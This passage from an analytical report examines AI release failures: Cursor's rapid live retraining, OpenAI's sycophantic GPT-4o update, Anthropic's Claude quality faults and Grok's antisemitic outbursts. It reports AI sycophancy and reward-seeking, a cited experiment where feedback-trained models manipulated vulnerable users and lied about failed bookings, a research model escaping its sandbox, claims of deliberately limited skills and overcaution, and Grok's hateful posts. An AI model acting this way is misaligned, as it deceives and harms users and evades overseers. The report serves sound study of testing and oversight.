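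The result may not apply directly to Composer. Højmark and colleagues did not study live retraining, and when users' reactions supply the reward, the grader and the users disagree less often. There is still a gap between what users want and how Cursor's software scores their reactions, and both published hacks exploited it. The effect may also not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a student project posted in December, used the same method and found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The reason may be that Olmo 3 had much less of this training than o3.

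Another December publication tries to explain when such traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy mathematical model, that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Composer's live training covers a wide variety of projects and users but scores them all by one company's rules. If the hypothesis holds, reward-seeking could develop there, though nobody has published a measurement of it in Composer.

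### Five hours against slower checks

A fast cycle helps with faults that show up quickly. If users start undoing edits within an hour, Cursor can correct the model the same day. In the earlier formula for expected harm, such faults have a short $T$.

Other checks are too slow for this schedule. At one update every five hours, about 14 new checkpoints come out during a three-day expert review, so the reviewers' verdict is about a model that has already been replaced. If someone finds a security hole two weeks after Composer wrote it, the model has been updated about 67 times since. Engineers would need a record of which checkpoint wrote each edit, and they would have to find out whether later checkpoints have the same fault. A reaction two weeks later is also too late to count as on-policy data.

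Frequent updates also make small losses, which comparisons with the previous version can miss, add up faster. Suppose Cursor had a safety test of 1,000 cases and Composer passed 95% of them. Chance alone would typically move the difference between two versions by about one percentage point, so a comparison with the previous version would not reveal a real loss of 0.1 points per update. Over 67 updates, that loss would add up to 6.7 points, which a comparison with a fixed older version would easily reveal.

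On-policy training does not require this pace. Cursor could serve one checkpoint for a week, collect data from it and make a single update, and the data would still come from the model being trained. But the model would improve more slowly, and expensive processors would stand idle while they wait, as Cassano noted of the existing loop. As a compromise, Cursor could run the fast loop on a small share of users who had agreed to it, and release one checkpoint a week to everyone else after a full review. It would then have less data for each update, which matters because users' reactions are a noisy signal.

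Cassano expects the interval between updates to grow as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will take longer to react. A longer interval would leave more time for review. But a user who returns after several hours may judge only the finished result, so training could fail to penalize a harmful step that doesn't spoil that result.

### Grok Build

Cursor's products have changed considerably since March. In July, Cursor and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, released Grok 4.5, a jointly trained model that Cursor called its first "for more than software engineering" (Engadget, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, 2026). Its successor, Grok 4.6, is designed mainly for long-running agents (Cursor, *Grok 4.6 is now Live!*). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August and renamed the product Grok Build at the end of November. Grok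 Build keeps Cursor's agent harness (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

These announcements add no results on live retraining, and it is unclear whether the five-hour loop continues under the new name or which models it would cover. But the way people use the product is changing. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), the rewritten interface can run dozens or even hundreds of agents at once. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes verification as the growing bottleneck in this kind of work. A programmer with a hundred agents will read much less of what each one does and so will complain about fewer faults, and Cursor's argument depends on those complaints.

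## GPT-4o in April 2025: an update that passed its A/B test and was withdrawn

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Some users had preferred the new version in an A/B test, but when OpenAI released it more widely, users complained loudly. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

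### Four days of exposure

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday they began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

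The flattering version was the default for roughly four days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The rollback took one of the four days. OpenAI spent most of the rest noticing the problem and deciding what to do, so an earlier warning would have helped more than a faster rollback.

A longer trial on a few users might not have given that warning, since the few who had tried the new version liked it. The complaints came after full release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. People in an A/B test see only their own conversations, where praise may seem deserved, but they can recognise flattery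 more easily when a stranger posts the praise they got for a terrible idea.

### Changes that looked good separately

OpenAI's developers usually test many small changes to training independently, then combine them into one model and evaluate that. The April update combined new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, among other changes. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

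A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply higher than a flattering one by $d_0$ and has weight $w_0$, while each of $n$ changes adds a pull towards flattery of size $p_j$. Training favours candour as long as

$$w_0 d_0 > \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j.$$

In an invented example, if the left side is 1 and each of three changes adds a pull of 0.4, any one change leaves a margin of 0.6 and any two leave 0.2. All three add up to 1.2, which exceeds the left side, so training starts to favour flattery. Three changes can therefore each do well in a separate test even when the combination is faulty.

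OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release but had no release test for sycophancy. With such a test, the developers might have caught the problem in the final model, or seen earlier that several changes were moving it toward sycophancy.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. In its first, simpler account, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that staff blamed the problem on giving too much weight to exchanges users had liked. OpenAI could measure how much each change contributed by retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time. Memory may have played only a small part. The company had seen cases where a user's stored history made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

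### What each check reported

Hill and Valentino-DeVries drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers built many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. The winning version was called HH internally. The table combines their reporting with OpenAI's account.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
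|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought it was slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
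| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the release process | No result |

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, though it had good reason to see the need for one. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not turned that work into a release test. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

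The two accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH prolonged conversations and praised the user too much, and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal objection.

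### The decision to launch

The evaluations and A/B tests looked good, but some experienced testers were uneasy about the model. OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers, who were picking up on something its metrics didn't capture. Simon Willison, a software developer who commented on OpenAI's account the day it came out, thought the biggest mistake was putting the evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the testers' judgment.

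The A/B result should have done little to reassure anyone about this particular worry, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose the testers' comments had put the chance that HH was mainly more flattering, rather than more useful, at 30%. If a flattering version wins such a test 90% of the time and a more useful one wins 70% of the time, then a win raises the chance of flattery to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.7} \approx 0.36.$$

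On these assumptions, the good result should have made OpenAI slightly more worried. A larger test wouldn't have changed this, since it would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the model.

In OpenAI's defence, testers often dislike changes that turn out to be harmless, and blocking every release that made them uneasy would stop many good updates. But instead of launching or cancelling HH, OpenAI could have held it for a few days while people compared a few hundred of its replies with the old model's and counted the unearned praise.

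### Why the test favoured the harmful version

The A/B test was also less independent of training than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating as one measure of whether it had improved. A model that learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and testing. Choosing the most popular of several candidates made this worse, because it favoured the version that flattered users most effectively.

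Daily return, like approval, is a weak measure of whether users benefit, because people return both to a useful chatbot and to one they have come to depend on. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. As Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. A rise in use is therefore poor evidence that users are better off, though heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more.

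Guardrail metrics based on the replies themselves, such as how often each version praised a bad plan or accepted a false claim, could have counted against HH.

### An earlier experiment on training for approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced a more extreme form of this failure in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had been through safety training. They had it talk to simulated users, retrained it on the users' positive and negative ratings, and repeated the process.

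The conversations covered therapy-like talks, bookings made with a faulty tool, advice on risky choices, and politics. Within a few rounds the model learned to encourage drug use when a user wanted encouragement, to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and to agree with extreme political views. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

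In another version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the text describing them hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the researchers removed the explicit hints of gullibility.

If a real model behaved like this, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about 200 vulnerable ones. They would rate the new version higher, and the rest would notice little difference. Average approval would rise slightly, and scores on any satisfaction survey might too.

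The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples, even as up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

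Standard sycophancy tests often failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the retrained model scored the same on them as the original. The sycophancy evaluation that OpenAI lacked would probably have caught HH, which flattered people in general, but it might miss a model that flatters only a few users. A better test would give the model the same question from users with different backgrounds and compare the answers.

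The experiment was a simulation, and the paper acknowledges that some of the situations were unrealistic. It also used approval as the main reward, whereas OpenAI combined approval with other rewards. The experiment shows that training on approval can teach a model to target vulnerable people, but it does not estimate how often this happens in real products.

Popularity and safety diverged again with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer in conversations about mental health, but some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the new version wasn't connecting with users, in a message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

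OpenAI also analysed a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. That would be about 560,000 people across ChatGPT, but only about 70 in an A/B test with 100,000. Those 70 would hardly change the test's average results, even if the new version affected them badly.

### What the rollback restored

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, which the company called GG and had released in late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The company could have restored an earlier version, but it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

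When an update bundles several changes, each step back to an earlier version removes improvements that users value along with the fault, so a company is tempted to stop at the first version that seems tolerable. To remove only the fault, it has to train a new version, which takes longer. It can at least run its new test for the fault on the old version before restoring it.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Reported cases can't establish how often ChatGPT caused or worsened a crisis. HH was in use for only a few days, so it probably can't account for the pattern the reporters traced through the spring and summer. Withdrawing HH fixed the most obvious version of a problem that had started earlier and continued afterwards.

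### What OpenAI changed

After the incident, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when an A/B test looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, let volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase before launch, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. It had expected the April update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

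The first of these changes addresses the mistake most directly, because it makes testers' concerns a formal part of the decision. Alpha tests are less certain to help, because volunteers who want to give feedback may be better than average at noticing flattery but are unlikely to include many of the people it would harm most. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should penalise flattery that people tire of, but someone who depends on a chatbot may stay satisfied for months.

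Experts told Fortune (2025) at the time that sycophancy had no easy fix. They regarded it as an industry-wide problem and thought that solving it fully would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer test that doesn't rely on users' approval. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the candidate model write a new one, which no user sees. Automated graders then look for bad behaviour in the new replies and estimate how common it will be after release. If OpenAI had replayed conversations from March 2025 with HH and graded the replies for flattery, it would probably have noticed the change, because HH flattered people in ordinary conversations.

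The evidence for the method is encouraging but mixed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on four releases in the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. When the frequency of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts. But across all 20 behaviours tracked for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. In the worst case, it forecast that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2.

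The method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Like shadow mode, it also tests only single replies, which is a serious limit for sycophancy because it can build up over a conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and several of the worst cases in the Times investigation involved such conversations.

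### OpenAI's release process by November 2026

By late 2026, OpenAI had more formal reviews and had shown that it would delay a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by staff exposed failures in a long-running model that existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the chair of the board's safety committee testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. In September, OpenAI cancelled a release, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

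On 18 November OpenAI set out its overall process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. An internal safety advisory group may check these decisions, and the board's committee oversees them.

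Before staff can use a model in their normal work, OpenAI tests whether it follows its developers' intentions and whether monitors can tell what it is doing. Some of these tests replay records of past coding work. Public release requires further evaluations, and outside organisations also test the most capable models. OpenAI reviews warnings from staff use for signs that the model's behaviour has changed.

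A control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, while the GPT-4o rollback took 24 hours. The two aren't equivalent, because stopping a research job affects only a few researchers, and a public service has to keep running while engineers switch models. A faster stop also wouldn't have shortened the two days it took to recognise the problem.

OpenAI strengthened this process after a research model escaped its isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems. Most attention therefore goes to dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and models that evade control. The April 2025 update changed the personality of an existing model, and reviews designed for powerful new models could easily treat such an update as minor, although OpenAI concluded in 2025 that no launch is small.

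Passing a review also does not demonstrate safety. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

### When users are attached to the old version

Removing an unhealthy trait can cause distress if people have become attached to it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, who analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates. In one, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. In the other, in February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after an Italian regulator raised concerns about children.

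In the 30 days after the change, the share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT and from 13% to 38% for Replika. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 15% for ChatGPT and about 20% for Replika also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

The people who post in these forums are probably more attached than most users, and the researchers studied their language without assessing their health. Some of the negative posts about GPT-5 may also have been complaints about its quality. The reaction to Replika's update may have been larger because the app focuses on intimate relationships, or because Replika gave no warning, while OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance. The study can't separate the two explanations.

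Users' attachment to a model makes their approval even less reliable as a guide to safety. A flattering version can win an A/B test, and its safer replacement can then lose one because people miss the flattery. Delay also makes a version harder to withdraw, because users have more time to grow attached to it. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, before many people could get used to it, but GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for over a year when GPT-5 replaced it.

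OpenAI responded to the complaints by letting paying subscribers go back to GPT-4o and letting users choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Keeping an old model available for a while gives people time to adjust, but those most attached to it are the most likely to keep using it, and they may include the people its agreeableness harms most. A company could reduce that risk by announcing an end date and applying the newer safeguards to the old model until then.

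## Claude and Grok: failures with no change to the model's weights

OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update by restoring older weights, because training had caused the fault. The companies involved in the incidents below say their models' weights did not change. Users of Anthropic's model Claude got worse answers in the summer of 2025 because of faults in the servers that run it, and again in the spring of 2026 because of changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler in July 2025 after an update to the code that assembles its instructions.

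The Claude faults lowered quality, but nobody reported safety problems. They are useful here because *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) give dates, rates and the reasons Anthropic's checks failed. Grok's failure was a safety failure, and xAI explained it more briefly. In every case the company fixed something other than the weights, so restoring an old checkpoint would not have helped.

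| Fault | When it was live | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025, later on some platforms | New routing rules |
| Claude: stray characters in replies | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Old server configuration restored |
| Claude: compiler bug | 25 or 26 August to 4 September 2025, or 12 September for one model | Old code restored, then a more exact calculation |
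| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Old default restored |
| Claude Code: reasoning deleted | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Code corrected |
| Claude Code: limit on reply length | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Instruction removed |
| Grok: obsolete instructions added | 7 to 8 July 2025 | Bot switched off, instructions deleted |

### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. It aims for equally good answers on all three, but each needs its own software, and a fault in that software can worsen answers for only some users.

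The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming feature, the ability to read up to a million tokens at once. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary, shorter requests. The fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

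About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, and some users could have repeated problems while others saw nothing unusual. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

The second fault was a configuration error on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

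The third fault involved how the model chooses each token. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one at random. To avoid nonsense, the software first discards the unlikely tokens. The most likely token should always be kept, but in December 2024 Anthropic found that on TPUs it was sometimes discarded.

The cause was rounding. Claude calculated the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits. The compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers because the chip handles those faster. For example, with invented figures, one step might calculate the leading token's probability as 0.4013 and another as 0.40. If the software then keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4013, it discards the leading token. Engineers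 added a workaround for the case they had found.

In August 2025 they rewrote this code to fix the rounding problem itself and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. This method should make mistakes only near the bottom of its list, where they hardly affect the answer, but in certain configurations it returned completely wrong results and could lose the most likely token. With the workaround gone, those results reached users.

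With this bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on how many requests the chip was processing together, which operations had run before, and even whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change on Opus 3 on 12 September, after users described matching symptoms. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as well. That was sensible, since the reversal had little downside and proof might have taken weeks.

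### Why canaries and benchmarks missed them

Anthropic already had most of the usual controls. It ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked samples by hand and released changes to small canary groups first. Anthropic gave several reasons why these controls failed.

Anthropic's evaluations were too noisy and missed the problems users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a coding agent makes a syntax error and then fixes it, a benchmark that scores the finished program records a success, but a programmer who watched it happen has a worse impression.

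Averages also hid the routing error. Suppose the wrong servers failed on an extra 10 requests in every 100. With 0.8% of the traffic, they would raise the overall failure rate by 0.08 percentage points, which nobody would notice. With 16% of the traffic, they would raise it by 1.6 points. Given enough requests, comparing the two groups of servers would have shown the full 10-point difference from the start. Google's advice to measure a canary separately from the rest of the service therefore also applies to groups of servers running the same model.

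Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers may read conversations, especially ones users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not look at the exchanges that had gone wrong. Loosening the rules would make faults easier to find but expose private work to more people. The company chose instead to build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

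Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but engineers did not connect the two at first because the change seemed ordinary. A team that runs canaries only for new models or new features would probably have released it too.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later, the problem was in the harness. Claude Code has an "effort" setting that controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium on 4 March 2026.

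Anthropic's tests had correctly shown that, on most tasks, the work would be slightly less intelligent but much faster. Anthropic thought this was worthwhile and explained the change in the product. Users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and after five weeks the company changed it back to high. It called the original decision "the wrong tradeoff". A better test might not have prevented that decision, although an average over all tasks may have hidden a larger loss on the hard ones.

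The next change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for an edit remain available to it later. It also keeps a temporary copy of the conversation, called a cache, so that the next message takes less computation to process. After an hour's pause, the cached copy is gone and the service has to process the whole conversation again. In comments reported by InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained that reprocessing a very long conversation could use up a good part of a user's allowance.

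Anthropic therefore decided to drop old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug made Claude Code drop it again on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept editing files and running commands with less and less record of why it was doing so. Users found it forgetful and repetitive, and some of its tool choices were odd. The repeated deletions also caused cache misses, which probably explains why users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

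A bug like this could easily cause harm in another setting. Suppose an agent works out early in a session that a settings file points to a live customer database, and decides not to edit the file. If the harness then deletes that reasoning, the agent may edit the file later that day, even though its weights are the same ones that passed every safety test.

The third change was to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic added a line limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. When complaints continued, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did (ablation) and ran a broader set of evaluations. The score on one of these evaluations fell by 3%.

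A loss of that size is hard to detect. If a model solves 70% of a set of tasks and a new instruction cuts this to 67%, testers need about 3,800 independent attempts with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 500 attempts each, chance would typically move the measured difference by about three points. Running both prompts on the same tasks reduces the number of attempts needed. Testers who look at many evaluations should also expect the score on one of them to fall by luck, but this score fell for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

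### What reviewers and staff didn't see

The deletion bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, which few tests include. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

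Many staff were also using a different build from the public one because they were testing new features. This is a general weakness of testing products on employees, who are the most likely to have unreleased software installed.

Anthropic described idle sessions as a corner case, but they are the normal way to work for some customers. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog entry about the company's account, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. The testers would have been more likely to include idle sessions if they had drawn their cases from records of how long real sessions last and how often people return to them.

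Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see related code from other projects, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is promising, but the engineers already knew the code contained a bug. In daily use, a reviewer also has to avoid flagging thousands of harmless changes, and Anthropic did not report how often its reviewer flags them.

### Tracing complaints to a change

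In both years the faults overlapped, which made both complaints and the results of repairs harder to interpret. From 26 March to 7 April 2026, Claude Code had both the lower effort setting and the deletion bug. After Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, the agent still forgot things in long sessions for another three days, so users could reasonably have concluded that effort had nothing to do with the problem. Likewise, some users still got bad answers after engineers fixed the stray characters on 2 September 2025, because the other two faults remained. An engineer who reverses one change at a time and watches the total number of complaints can easily rule out a change that was causing some of them.

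It works better to compare users who had a change with users who didn't. To do this, the engineer needs to know, for each complaint, which server answered, which build the user had, and which prompt and settings were active. In April, a coarse comparison helped. Customers who called the same models directly, without Claude Code, had no trouble, which suggested that the weights were not the cause.

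Records of what the agent did are also more informative than impressions of its intelligence. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user whose audit InfoQ described, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to start editing before researching the problem, and that it was reasoning less deeply. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything she claimed, but the symptoms she reported fit the faults Anthropic found. A company could count how often its agent reads a file before changing it. This wouldn't require anyone to read users' code, so it would avoid part of the privacy problem.

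A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a programmer notices a drop in quality and adjusts, but no one is watching an automated pipeline, so the damage may go unnoticed until several tasks later. Another user reported that the instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. This is only one person's report, and the user may have found other instructions with a similar purpose. The question would be easier to settle if Anthropic announced each change to the prompt, as a third commenter asked.

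OpenAI had made a similar search in the autumn of 2025, after complaints about Codex, its coding agent. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported on 31 October that the Codex team had found no single large fault. The team blamed a mixture of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features. The team missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch (2026), an outside developer, traced it to a security measure that ran before the program's main code and had first shipped on 1 October. The developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with benchmarks and a way to reproduce the problem, and OpenAI fixed it soon afterwards, more than three months after release.

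Complaints have since become harder to interpret, because a company may also limit a model on purpose. In its April report, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports that in June the company removed undisclosed limits on AI research from a later model, Fable 5. In November, some users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning work. According to *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade such answers when it serves the model, but that it had limited some research skills of Fable 5.2 in training. The spokesperson attributed other complaints to overcaution. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell which of these caused it, and undisclosed limits make honest bug reports less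 useful.

### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok has a public account on X, @grok, which replies when users mention it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code upstream of this bot. xAI (2025) explained in *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* that the update had accidentally added instructions the company no longer used. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

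The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and endorsed antisemitic conspiracy theories. Jewish Insider reported that it also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and sexually assaulting him. Staff noticed bad replies that morning and switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. By then the update had been live for just over 16 hours, including at least three hours after staff noticed the replies.

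xAI used ablations to find the cause, as Anthropic later did. xAI said the instructions about tone and engagement led Grok to put pleasing the user above its other values. In a thread that already contained hate speech, Grok continued in the same tone when it should have refused. The company deleted the instructions, rewrote the surrounding system, and tested it on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong. It also added monitoring and pre-release checks, and promised to publish Grok's new prompt.

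xAI said it already tested each new model by itself and then again inside the bot, with the bot's special prompt and a range of X personas. It did not explain how the update got past these tests. They may have used the intended prompt, while the upstream code added the old instructions only in live use. A simple safeguard would be to record the complete text that the model receives in production and raise an alarm when it contains a line that nobody has approved. That check needs no judgement about whether a reply is offensive, so it could run within minutes of an update.

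Switching off the bot stopped new posts, and xAI deleted some of the old ones, but jokes about them had already spread. A week later, the company found that when users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison noted at the time that xAI had to add an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity.

### Doubts about xAI's explanation

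In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress that the incident was "a bug, plain and simple". In her letter, which Jewish Insider obtained, she said the company had not changed the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No*, written the day after the posts, gives this some outside support. It notes that by all reports the private version of Grok had behaved normally and only the public bot had failed. If both used the same weights, something other than the weights caused the failure.

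The update that xAI blamed may account for the worst posts, but it came too late to account for an earlier reply about "Jewish executives" in Hollywood. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes that reply, which was already in the news on Sunday 6 July, a day before the update.

A deliberate change more likely caused the earlier reply. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that over that weekend xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, then removed the instruction on Tuesday 8 July. xAI did not mention this instruction in its explanation. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports tests in which that summer's prompt changes had moved Grok's answers to the right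 on more than half of the questions by 11 July.

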